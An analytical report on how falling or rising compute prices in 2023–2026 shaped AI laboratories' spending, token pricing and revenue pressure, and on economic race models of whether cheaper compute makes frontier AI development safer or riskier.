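When compute gets cheaper, the provider's own compute bill can rise or fall. In the simplest case of the model, where the two firms do not compete with each other, suppose the cost coefficient for preparing data is 0.5. Halving the coefficient for compute from 2 to 1 then raises the provider's compute bill by 39%. Halving it from 0.25 to 0.125 cuts the bill by 28%, because once compute is cheap, the cost of preparing data holds back purchases. A laboratory might likewise spend less on chips after prices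 fell if it were short of good data or of researchers to design experiments.

Qian and colleagues also describe a 2007 finding by Demirhan and others that falling technology costs can reduce profits when customers find it hard to switch suppliers, because companies overspend on quality early to win customers they expect to keep. Many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little notice, which weakens this effect, but the multi-year contracts the company now offers would strengthen it.

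### When cheaper chips ease revenue pressure

A laboratory needs new revenue less urgently when its expected revenue exceeds its bill by a wider margin. A smaller bill therefore doesn't reduce the urgency if expected revenue falls by more than the bill does. The table shows the effect of halving the market price of compute under each assumption, starting from three laboratories and a $900 billion prize. In one of the last two rows, only one laboratory gets the lower price, and in the other, a rule limits each laboratory to 200 units.

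| Assumption | Bill before ($bn) | Bill after ($bn) | Expected revenue after ($bn) | Change in margin ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic contest | 200 | 200 | 300 | 0 |
| Investors' limit of $120bn | 120 | 120 | 300 | 0 |
| 150 units under old contracts | 200 | 275 | 300 | −75 |
| Two new entrants | 260 | 174 | 180 | −34 |
| Prize shrinks to $600bn | 200 | 133 | 200 | −33 |
| Prize grows to $1,200bn | 200 | 267 | 400 | +33 |
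| Discount for one laboratory only | 200 | 216 | 540 | +224 |
| Legal limit of 200 units each | 200 | 100 | 300 | +100 |

A discount helps a laboratory most when its rivals do not get it. The favored laboratory buys more compute and spends slightly more, and its chance of winning rises to 60%. Each rival's margin falls from $100 billion to $36 billion, so the pressure to commercialize shifts to the rivals. AMD granted OpenAI rights to its shares, which could have some of this effect if other laboratories cannot get similar terms.

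If laboratories face a limit on how much compute they can use, cheaper chips lower their spending, because no laboratory can use the money saved to get ahead of its rivals. The limit must apply to the laboratories themselves. If a shortage of chips or buildings limits compute instead, suppliers could keep the saving.

Without such a limit, a general cut in chip prices eases the pressure to commercialize mainly where laboratories have little use for more compute, or where new customers bring in more revenue than the extra compute costs. Even if laboratories use about as much compute as before, the saving goes to their customers unless they keep their own prices up.

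Cheaper chips may also lower spending temporarily, because a laboratory that can renegotiate its rental price pays less immediately, while new data centers take months or years to build. If the laboratory's elasticity of demand were 0.2 in the first year, a 20% price cut would reduce its bill by 16% that year. If the elasticity rose to 1.5 once the laboratory had time to expand, its bill would end up 12% higher than before the cut.

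## How laboratories responded when compute prices moved

The contest model predicts that laboratories will spend any saving from cheaper compute on more compute. Prices have moved a great deal since 2023, so this prediction can be compared with what laboratories did, but the comparison is difficult because laboratories are big enough to move prices themselves. For example, if Anthropic ordered more accelerators, it could push up rental prices and so increase its own bill further. The most useful cases are price changes with another cause, such as a better chip, a new seller or a government rule.

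### Cheaper computation and larger bills

The cost of computation has fallen for years because each generation of chips does more work per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, measured in H100 equivalents. Nvidia's revenue rose 65% over nearly the same period, so customers paid about 45% less per unit of computing power.

The effect of the lower price on buying depends on how much customers would have bought at the old price. If demand would have stayed flat, the elasticity was about 1.8, and the lower price raised spending. If demand would have grown by 65% anyway, the elasticity was 1, and the lower price had no effect on spending. If demand would have doubled, the elasticity was about 0.7, and spending would have grown faster without the fall in price. AI companies' revenue and funding grew so quickly in 2025 that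 the two lower values are quite plausible.

It is also hard to tell from Anthropic's figures whether lower prices led it to buy more compute. It had the equivalent of about 209,000 H100s at the end of 2024 and 1.2 million a year later, nearly six times as many. Its compute spending rose from a rate of $3.58 billion a year to about $13.6 billion in early 2026, nearly four times as much. Each unit therefore cost roughly a third less, though both estimates of its compute are rough. But Anthropic's sales were growing several times over, so it would probably have bought more compute at any price.

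Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Nvidia's sales doubled in the year to October 2026. If compute sold also grew 2.5-fold in that year, the price per unit would have fallen by only about a fifth, less than half as much as in 2025. Newer chips are especially good at running agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Epoch AI's *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (2026) found that the world's capacity for this work grew much faster than one would expect from the sales figures.

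Nvidia's gross margin barely changed during this period, so the savings came from better chips rather than from lower supplier margins. Laboratories might respond differently to a lower margin, because a discount on existing chips would not make those chips uncompetitive or give every laboratory a reason to replace them, the way a better chip does.

### Competition from other chips

Google and Amazon have their own accelerators but have not cut their purchases from Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that each accounted for about 8% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024 and about 9% in 2025, when that revenue was growing fast. These shares are uncertain. One industry analyst cited by Epoch AI argued that Google could not get enough TPUs and had to buy GPUs instead. If so, rival chips were adding to the total supply more than replacing Nvidia's.

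OpenAI is also developing a chip, code-named Jalapeño. In early December 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was in talks to put it in an SB Energy data center. With its own chip, OpenAI could avoid Nvidia's margin on part of its fleet, but would still pay the companies that make the chip and its memory.

Competition has had no visible effect on Nvidia's average margin, which was still about 75% in October 2026, but it may have held down the price of new systems. Nishball and colleagues found that a Vera Rubin system costs only about 2% more per watt than the latest Blackwell system, although it does more than twice as much work per watt. Chip makers usually charge more per watt as their chips improve. Nvidia may have feared losing orders to TPUs, but Nishball and colleagues attributed the small increase to Nvidia not yet realizing how much its customers would now pay.

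There is little evidence of laboratories winning discounts by threatening to switch suppliers, because the contracts are private. In the best-known example, SemiAnalysis estimated in *TPUv7: Google Takes a Swing at the King* (2025) that OpenAI had saved about 30% on its Nvidia fleet before installing any TPUs. The saving came from Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI, not from lower chip prices. Nvidia later invested much less than it had proposed, so the real saving was probably smaller. AMD's grant of share rights to OpenAI is better documented, but it was an offer from a new seller and is weak evidence of how Nvidia responded.

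Antitrust law may be one reason Nvidia prefers investments to selective discounts. According to Nishball and colleagues, Nvidia has more freedom to charge customers different prices for memory than for GPUs, because memory does not raise the antitrust concerns that GPUs do. By investing in a laboratory, Nvidia can favor it without changing the list price.

Regulators in several countries have looked into Nvidia's conduct. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that the US Justice Department was examining whether Nvidia made it hard to change suppliers and penalized buyers that also used other chips. Nvidia said it had not received a subpoena. Reuters reported the same year that France's competition authority was preparing charges. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's anti-monopoly law, in a case about its purchase of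 the networking company Mellanox. By the end of 2025, none of the three authorities had published a finding on what Nvidia charges laboratories. The American inquiry is the most relevant to laboratories' costs because, if Nvidia does penalize customers that use rival chips, a threat to switch is risky and wins smaller discounts.

### Rising rental prices in 2026

The price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to $1.70 in October 2025. It then rose to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Prices for newer chips rose much further. The table shows the hourly price of a B200, a Blackwell GPU, on an index that the data company Ornn compiles from short-term rentals.

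| Date in 2026 | B200 rental price ($ per hour) |
|---|---|
| Early March | 2.31 |
| April | 4.95 |
| Late August | About 6.10 |
| November 8 (peak) | About 9.95 |
| November 23 | 9.07 |
| Early December | 8.92 |

These prices come from three accounts of the Ornn index. A post by the investor Tomasz Tunguz covers the spring, *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026) covers August and November, and *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026) covers December. The August and peak prices are calculated from the percentage changes.

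Other indexes give lower prices. In early December, when Ornn put the B200 at $8.92, S&P's new Platts index had it at $8.24 and SemiAnalysis at $6.62. Ornn's price had risen 40% in three months, and SemiAnalysis's only 20%. Most of the data comes from smaller, specialized cloud companies, whereas the largest clouds do more of their business under long contracts. According to SemiAnalysis's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, only its H100 index includes a survey of contract prices, and its other indexes rely on prices collected from the market. The indexes are therefore a better guide to the direction of prices than to what a frontier laboratory pays.

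Laboratories kept buying as prices rose in the spring. SemiAnalysis found that they renewed their old H100 and H200 clusters, which kept those chips from returning to the market, and added shorter rentals to their usual four- and five-year contracts. Some customers renewed H100s at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some signed until 2028. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported from an early set of forward prices that others paid more than the current price to secure future capacity. Higher prices therefore led to longer commitments, which increase the need for revenue later.

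Customers bore part of the shortage. Tunguz reported in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (2026) that Anthropic had outages and OpenAI cancelled products. According to Nishball and colleagues, Anthropic also restricted its coding tool, Claude Code, to subscriptions costing at least $100 a month and blocked some outside software from using its subscriptions. These steps saved compute without reducing the amount available for research.

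Anthropic's margins help explain why higher compute prices did not deter it. A laboratory with a 70% gross margin would lose money on serving customers only if the price of compute more than tripled, so Anthropic could pay a premium for short-term compute in the third quarter and still make money on each extra sale.

The laboratories themselves caused part of the spring rise. Tunguz found that every major model release since September 2025 had come before or alongside a jump in the price of a B200. New models attract users, and serving those users takes more chips. Outside factors also contributed. Memory had become so expensive that server makers raised their prices, by more than the extra cost of the memory, and some cloud companies postponed or abandoned new data centers. Laboratories kept buying through this rise too, which suggests their demand is not very sensitive to price over a few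 months.

### The November fall

Rental prices for the B300 and GB300, the newest Blackwell chips in wide use, fell 10% in November, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), which cites SemiAnalysis. This was the first monthly fall on record for most contract types. Ornn's B300 index fell 24% between mid-October and November 23.

New supply seems to have caused much of the fall. For most of 2026, large laboratories and cloud companies had taken almost all new capacity on five-year contracts, leaving few chips for anyone who wanted a term under three years. Three new sources then appeared at about the same time. Nvidia was helping smaller cloud companies bring more than 600 megawatts into service, mostly for one- to three-year rentals. SpaceX was building up to 3 gigawatts, which it planned to offer on short contracts. Data centers that had served overseas customers were looking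 for new tenants for about 300 megawatts because of new US export rules. By early December, a buyer could order 20,000 GB300s for February 2027 and negotiate the price.

SpaceX cut its price for small Blackwell clusters by 20% to 35%, from about $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12. The new price is close to what Anthropic and Google already paid for much larger orders, so the cut removed a premium for small customers without giving the largest laboratories a better price. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that only clusters of about 5,000 GPUs or fewer were getting cheaper. EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX’s Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026) reports him as saying that tightly connected clusters, the kind needed to train large models, were becoming more expensive. Musk has an interest in high rental prices, but the two-part market he described is consistent with SpaceX's price cuts.

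Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on a SpaceX cluster of about 50,000 H200s, an improved version of the H100. SpaceX offered the cluster to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 per chip-hour, 23% below the market price. At that price, the cluster costs about $2.2 billion a year, or roughly 6% of Anthropic's annual compute bill at its third-quarter rate of spending.

The decision could mean that Anthropic needs less compute or that it has better chips. A GB300 at $12 an hour costs 2.4 times as much as an H200 at $5. But it produces roughly 17 times as much output as the original H100, so it would still be much cheaper per unit of output than an H200. A laboratory that could get enough GB300s would return its H200s even if its need for compute were growing. Anthropic may also have expected rental prices to fall further by the time it needed more.

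SpaceX is also a frontier developer, since it owns xAI, which makes the Grok models. While cutting its own prices, it advertised for GB300s to rent, provided they were already running. Musk said the rented chips would serve Grok's users so that all of Colossus 2, except the part SpaceX rents out, could be used for training. This is the most direct evidence of what a laboratory wanted from the easier market, which was more compute for its next model, though SpaceX could have wanted those chips at the old price too.

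The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* reports that brokers knew of AI startups quietly looking for tenants for their spare servers. A startup that contracts for 1,000 GPUs at $12 an hour each owes $105 million a year. If it sublets them all at $10, its annual loss falls to about $18 million. Subletting makes a compute commitment much less risky while the market is strong, but it helps least when many companies have spare chips at once.

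The fall may not last. Ornn's index for the B200 recovered part of its loss before slipping again, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) shows B200 and B300 prices moving in opposite directions in the last week of November. According to a JPMorgan forecast that Parekh quotes, AI chip shipments could rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, which would push prices down. But CoreWeave's bonds have fallen to record lows, and lenders have become more cautious about small cloud companies, which will add fewer chips if they can't borrow. Rental prices could also fall much further before owners lose money, since Ornn estimates that a B200 at late-2026 prices earns back its purchase price in about nine months.

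### Token prices and customers' spending

Laboratories charge business customers by the token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. From late August to late November, the price of renting a B200 chip rose 48%, while the average price of Anthropic's tokens fell from $1.46 to $0.75 per million. A laboratory renting chips at the market price would have needed to sell about 2.9 times as many tokens per hour in late November as in late August to cover the same share of its rent.

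Competition and better technology explain more of the fall in AI prices. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Better software also made the cuts affordable. Nishball and colleagues reported that software improvements alone raised one B300's output from about 1,000 to about 14,000 tokens a second in a test on an open model.

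In late 2025, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 at a third of the price of earlier Opus models. Nishball and colleagues believe that its margin on Opus rose anyway, because its costs per token fell even faster. Many customers also switched from the cheaper Sonnet models to Opus, which raised Anthropic's average revenue per token. Both Anthropic and its customers gained from cheaper computation in that period.

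Cheaper tokens brought in much more money for most of 2026. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many companies' models, paid token use grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November while the average price fell 83%. Spending grew 7.6-fold (EconoTimes, *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell*, 2026). Among customers of Ramp, a company that manages business spending, token use rose 11.1-fold and spending on tokens rose 4.7-fold (Tunguz, *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, 2026).

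The effect weakened in the autumn. EconoTimes gives an elasticity for OpenRouter's customers of 5.5 in the second quarter and 1.2 in the fourth, and in the latest four weeks their use rose 39% with almost no increase in spending. Ramp's customers spent 42% more on tokens in July, but only 1.5% more over August and September combined and 1.65% more in October. The largest spenders slowed down first. Ramp's co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, thinks much of the work companies give to AI no longer needs a smarter model, so a lower price adds little demand. Spending then picked up and was 12% higher in the week to November 15 than a month earlier.

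These elasticities are rough because the average price depends on what customers buy as well as on price lists. *State of AI 2026* (OpenRouter, 2026) found that agents sent 79% of the tokens on OpenRouter by November, up from 19% in December 2025. Agents reread their own work many times, and laboratories charge much less for text that a model has recently processed. In the spring, Anthropic's list price for such text on Opus was a tenth of the normal price. A shift to agents therefore lowers the average price and raises the number of tokens even if no laboratory changes its prices.

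An elasticity near 1 is bad for a laboratory's finances. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the market's average price fell by 39% while token sales rose by 79%. A laboratory with the same changes would earn about 9% more revenue, but its compute bill for serving customers would grow faster than its revenue unless its cost per token also fell by at least 39%. This resembles the contest with a smaller prize, in which laboratories pass savings to customers and need revenue as much as before.

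### Scarcity imposed by a government rule

Since November 19, 2026, US companies have needed a license to supply advanced AI chips to data centers that provide significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Chinese laboratories had been renting Nvidia chips in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia, because they could not import them. The rule is closer to a natural experiment than most price changes, since it cut one group of laboratories' supply of compute for reasons unrelated to their sales.

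Moonshot, the Chinese laboratory behind the Kimi models, expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026). If each major release takes a fixed amount of compute, this means Moonshot expects to lose about half its compute supply.

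This forecast was made within weeks of the rule, and Moonshot has an interest in showing that the rule does harm. Moonshot may also find other chips or more efficient methods. Still, the forecast supports the view that the amount of compute a laboratory has affects how often it can release models. Extra compute might let laboratories elsewhere release models more often, although a laboratory with plenty of chips may be waiting on data, staff or safety tests instead.

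Outside China, the rule added slightly to supply. Estimates of the capacity returning to the market range from 300 megawatts (SemiAnalysis) to about 1 gigawatt (the head of one cloud company, in the report by Сизов). At SemiAnalysis's ratio of about 24,000 GB300s per 50 megawatts, that is equivalent to 144,000 to 480,000 chips, or 0.6% to 2% of forecast 2027 shipments. Ornn saw a single small drop in short-term prices after the rule, and the data company Silicon Data saw no effect on demand. An addition this small is unlikely to change what any American laboratory does.

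### Where the savings went

A laboratory can use a saving on compute to reduce its losses, lower its prices or buy more compute. The closest available measure of how laboratories make this choice is how Anthropic divided its extra revenue in 2026, as shown in its quarterly accounts.

| Change from the previous quarter ($bn) | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | +6.9 | +5.4 |
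| Compute and infrastructure | +2.2 | +4.3 |
| Other costs | +2.0 | +2.7 |
| Operating result | +2.7 | −1.6 |

In the second quarter, Anthropic served many more customers with capacity it had ordered earlier, and 39% of its extra revenue went toward improving its operating result. In the third quarter, an amount equal to 80% of the extra revenue went to compute. Some of that paid for higher prices rather than more chips, because Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on expensive short-term compute. If that compute cost 50% more than it would have under Anthropic's long-term contracts, the premium was about $1.7 billion, while the total compute bill rose by $4.3 billion. The operating result fell by less than the $2.0 billion donation charge.

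OpenAI planned to keep burning cash at nearly the same rate after tripling its revenue, which suggests that it also spent the gains from better chips on growth. Between 2023 and late 2026, laboratories used the savings from cheaper computation mainly to buy more compute. They also passed a large share to customers through lower token prices, especially after August. The smallest share went to reducing losses, and at Anthropic that reduction lasted one quarter. This pattern fits the contest model, but it would also appear if laboratories had simply been growing as fast as investors and customers allowed.

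There is much less evidence on how laboratories respond to lower rental prices. By early December, the November fall had lasted only a few weeks and had hardly reached the large clusters that frontier laboratories rent, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had reported results for the quarter. A better test will come in 2027, when Anthropic can give notice on its SpaceX contracts. If prices fall, Anthropic could pay less for the same chips, which would improve its financial results, or keep paying about $3.1 billion a month and get more chips.

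## Economic theory on whether cheaper compute lowers safety

In the contest model, laboratories use the savings from cheaper compute to buy more of it. If this holds, safety depends on whether they use the extra chips to build stronger models or to work on making models safe. More safety work does not guarantee safer models, because a stronger model may need much more of it.

### How performance and safety use compute

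Jensen and colleagues built the model that addresses this question most directly. Each laboratory buys compute at a price r and divides it between performance and safety:

performance: p = B × (performance compute)^β

odds of safety: s = A × (safety compute)^α × p^(−θ)

The odds of safety are the chance that a laboratory causes no disaster divided by the chance that it causes one. Odds of 9 mean a 90% chance of no disaster.

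| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α | Percentage rise in the odds of safety from 1% more safety compute |
| β | Percentage rise in performance from 1% more performance compute |
| θ | Percentage fall in the odds of safety when performance rises by 1% |
| A, B | How productive a laboratory is at safety and at performance |
| d | A laboratory's loss in a disaster, where winning the race is worth 1 |

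The parameter θ measures the trade-off between safety and performance. When θ is zero, a stronger model is no harder to keep safe. It can be negative if customers want only products that are both capable and safe, and Jensen and colleagues give self-driving cars as an example.

A laboratory's chance of winning, q, is its share of the total performance of all laboratories. If σ is the chance that nobody causes a disaster, each laboratory tries to maximize

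σq − (1 − σ)d − r × (compute bought)

In the main version, any laboratory can cause a disaster on its own, so σ is the product of the laboratories' separate chances of avoiding one. In another version, only the winner can cause a disaster. Either way, a laboratory that moves compute from safety to performance improves its own chance of winning, while its rivals bear part of the added danger.

### When a higher price raises safety

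For identical laboratories, a higher compute price raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β. To see why, suppose a laboratory doubles both its performance compute and its safety compute. The extra safety compute multiplies the odds of safety by 2^α, and the extra performance divides them by 2^(θβ). Together they multiply the odds by 2^(α−θβ), which is less than 1 when θ is greater than α/β.

If α and β are both 0.5, quadrupling the compute for either use doubles its effect, and doubling the compute for both uses leaves the odds of safety unchanged when θ = 1. When θ = 1.5, that doubling multiplies the odds by 0.84, so odds of 9 to 1 fall to about 7.6 to 1. When θ = 0.5, it multiplies them by 1.19, so odds of 9 to 1 rise to about 10.7 to 1.

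Laboratories in the model don't have to expand both uses equally. The next table shows the model's solution for two identical laboratories when the price of compute halves. Each starts with odds of 9, and a disaster causes each a loss equal to half the value of the prize.

| After the price halves | θ = 0.5 | θ = 1 | θ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety compute | +84% | +100% | +109% |
| Performance compute | +110% | +100% | +79% |
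| Each laboratory's odds of safety | 10.1 | 9.0 | 8.4 |
| Chance of a disaster (19.0% before) | 17.2% | 19.0% | 20.1% |

At θ = 1.5, the laboratories put more of their new compute into safety, which prevents over half of the fall in the odds, but they still end up less safe than before. Their bills change by 3% or less in every column, so nearly all the saving goes into more compute.

The price has a modest effect in this example. Even a tenfold fall, similar to the fall in the cost of model output from the H100 to the latest Blackwell system, would raise the chance of disaster only to 22.6% at θ = 1.5. The size of the effect would differ with other starting values.

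Jensen and colleagues could not prove most of their results algebraically, so they solved the model for many combinations of parameter values and checked that each pattern held. The dividing line, θ = α/β, is better supported, because at that value the price drops out of the equations for identical laboratories.

They did not estimate θ. They based their equation for performance on many experiments in which AI systems improved steadily with more compute, but they found much less research on how safety improves. They cite a 2022 study by Bai and others, in which helpfulness and harmlessness improved at similar rates as language models grew. This suggests that cheaper compute could help safety. But that study taught chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and θ could be much higher for a different task, such as finding out whether a capable agent conceals its aims.

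### Discounts for one laboratory

A cloud company or government can also make compute cheaper for one laboratory but not its rivals. Jensen and colleagues found that a large enough discount of this kind can bring the chance of disaster close to zero, while a small one may raise it. The same example shows this at θ = 1.5.

| Discount for one laboratory | Its chance of winning | Chance of a disaster |
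|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 19.0% |
| 50% | 56% | 19.3% |
| 75% | 62% | 19.3% |
| 90% | 69% | 18.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 15.2% |

If one of two laboratories gets a 50% discount on compute, it builds a stronger model, and both laboratories become slightly less safe. If the discount is 99%, the other laboratory can hardly compete. The favored laboratory then has little to gain from more performance and gives up almost nothing by being safe.

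This benefit depends on the prize being a fixed size. If a laboratory also gains from having a stronger model when it has no serious rival, it may keep putting its cheap compute into performance. Real discounts are also much smaller. In this example, a 30% discount, which is OpenAI's estimated saving on Nvidia chips, would do slight harm.

The best laboratory to subsidize depends on how the laboratories differ. Jensen and colleagues simulated a case in which one laboratory was twice as productive at performance and a subsidy halved the price of compute. If every laboratory can cause a disaster and θ is low, helping the less productive laboratory is safer, because a laboratory that falls further behind cuts corners to keep up. At a moderately high θ, helping the more productive one is safer, because a longer lead takes some pressure off it. At a very high θ, subsidizing nobody is safest.

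Subsidizing the more careful laboratory is the better choice if it thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does and only the winner can cause a disaster. When the laboratories' beliefs differ only a little, the subsidy often reduces safety.

When laboratories differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidizing the less worried one is safer than subsidizing the more worried one for many parameter values in the model. A subsidy for the more worried laboratory leads its rival to cut safety. If the less worried laboratory gets the subsidy instead, it gains a lead and some room for safety work, and the more worried one still won't cut its own safety very far. Suppliers that finance a laboratory because of its reputation for caution cannot assume that they are making the race safer.

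### What the model leaves out

The laboratories in this model have no debts, investors or product revenue, and the only pressure on them is to be first. The model therefore cannot show whether cheaper compute would give a laboratory time to finish its tests. For a laboratory as short of cash as OpenAI, that time could matter more than the change of one or two percentage points in the example.

Compute is also the only input in the model. A real safety team may be short of researchers or good test methods, and cheaper chips would then add little to its output. The same is true of capability teams, so it is unclear which way this omission biases the result.

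Each laboratory in the model decides only once, and none can enter or leave the race. The model probably makes cheap compute look safer than it is, because it leaves out entry. In the earlier example of entry, halving the price raised the number of laboratories from three to five. If each had an independent 90% chance of causing no disaster, the chance that none caused one would fall from 73% to 59%, even if no laboratory behaved differently.

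### More laboratories in the race

Economic models of this problem go back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In this model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by taking fewer safety precautions. Adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks helps a team more than skill does.

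Gan estimates how much rivalry speeds up laboratories. The model covers a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory uses 5% of its compute for safety research and divides the rest between capability research and customers.

Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a laboratory's odds of beating that rival to the commercial prize by 2.5. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all of them. The table compares racing with a common rule that sets the same research share for every laboratory to maximize their joint profit.

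| | Compute used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing laboratories | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three racing laboratories | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing laboratories | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The row for three laboratories is an assumption, and the other rows follow from it. The 18 months and the 75% come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the value of a head start so that three laboratories would put half their compute into research. If the chance of catastrophe with three racing laboratories is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

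Gan expresses the pressure to race as the reduction in danger that a laboratory would require to accept one more month of delay. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risk over the takeoff. The common rule accepts a month's delay if it lowers this total by 0.0025, while a racing laboratory requires about 0.083, 33 times as much. Roughly nine-tenths of the larger figure comes from the chance to take the prize from rivals, and most of the rest comes from each laboratory counting only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The calculation does not include compute bills.

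A laboratory that used its savings on compute to slow down alone would therefore reduce the chance of catastrophe by less than a common rule could. If one of the three laboratories cut its research to the share set by the common rule, its rivals would cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, and this reduction would be 27% of what the same rule would achieve if it applied to all three.

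Under Gan's equations, if compute suddenly doubled and the three laboratories kept half of it in research, the takeoff would last 14.4 months instead of 18, and the chance of catastrophe would rise to a little over 81%. But the condition for a stable race also holds if each laboratory cuts its research share to 25%. In that case, the takeoff still lasts 18 months, and the extra compute goes to customers.

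In Gan's model, four or five laboratories already use the maximum compute allowed for research. If their compute doubled, they could put nearly all of it into speed, which might shorten the takeoff to 11.5 months. Cheap compute is therefore more dangerous in a crowded race, and it also makes a crowded race more likely. This calculation tends to overstate the danger, because the model assumes that safety research depends only on its share of compute, not on the total.

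*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also found that whether extra resources improve safety depends on the number of firms. In the model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks, and divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of catastrophe from AGI when there are few firms, but raises that risk when the number of firms exceeds a critical level.

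When there are more firms than that, they expect to lose from achieving AGI but race anyway. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Adding firms also makes the race riskier when the industry's total resources stay the same, because a larger share of those resources goes into speed.

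The authors suggest limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they can afford both safety and new capabilities. Lower supplier margins would support competitors in this way but would not limit their number. High margins may keep some firms out, but they also take resources from the firms already in the race.

The two models of resource prices differ in what determines the outcome. In Jensen and colleagues' model, the outcome for identical laboratories depends on the relation between compute, performance and safety, while in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model it depends on the number of firms. A regulator could count firms much more easily than it could measure θ, but would still have to guess the critical number.

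### Whether rivals can slow down together

In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and Jensen and colleagues, developers choose once and cannot respond to one another. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that can each set their development speed anywhere from zero to one and change it at any time. Safety advances at a fixed speed between those limits. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits.

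Slowing down can pay because the rival also fears a disaster. With a safety speed of 0.5 and typical values for profits, the outcome depends on how high the risk is once development gets ahead of safety:

| Risk per unit of time | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both firms racing |
| 0.5 to 1 | Both racing, or both keeping pace with safety |
| Above 1 | Both keeping pace with safety |

These values assume that a firm's profit grows at a rate of 2 with its own progress and shrinks at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and that the risk stays constant once a firm is ahead of safety. The lower cutoff is the gap between the top development speed and the safety speed, multiplied by the difference between the two profit rates. The upper cutoff is that gap multiplied by the profit rate for a firm's own progress.

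In the middle range, the firms can get stuck in a race that both would prefer to avoid. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the leader slows down until its rival catches up, but the rival then keeps racing. The leader gives up its lead for only a short period of safety and earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start.

Development costs nothing in this model, so compute has no price, but cheaper compute could still matter by raising the top speed of development. Suppose the risk is 0.6 and the top speed rises from 1 to 1.2 while safety still advances at 0.5. The cutoffs rise to 0.7 and 1.4, and the firms move from the middle range to the range where only racing can last. To keep the cutoffs unchanged, safety would have to speed up from 0.5 to 0.7, a 40% gain compared with 20% for development.

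Secrecy also makes it harder for firms to slow down together. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so breaking an understanding becomes more tempting. In *Racing to the precipice*, by contrast, teams take more risks when they know more about each other. The results probably differ because teams in that model cannot slow down or speed up later in response to what they learn. Frontier laboratories release models every few months and watch each other closely, so Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that firms can react to each other fits them better.

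### Whether serving customers slows the frontier

Revenue pressure might also make AI safer by diverting chips from research. A laboratory that must earn money needs chips to serve its customers, and it cannot use those chips to train its next model. On this argument, cheaper compute would relieve the pressure and let the laboratory move chips back into research, which would speed up frontier AI development.

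*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a way to estimate the size of this effect. It uses the same takeoff model for a single laboratory, starting with 50% of compute in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. In the model, halving the capability research share to 25% delays the end of the takeoff by 4.1 months, from 18 months to 22.1.

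The delay is short for such a large cut partly because research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, so half the compute still gives 71% of the speed. The laboratory's total compute also doubles every six months, so it reaches the later stages with more chips. Without that growth, the delay would be 7.5 months. If every laboratory halved its research share, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 66%.

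In Gan's model, slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up before each new capability arrives, but it also exposes people to the dangers of each AI model for longer. The first effect is larger at Gan's assumed rate of safety progress. If safety research were less than about a sixth as productive as assumed, slowing down would increase risk. Moving compute from research to customers therefore lowers risk only if safety researchers make good use of the extra time.

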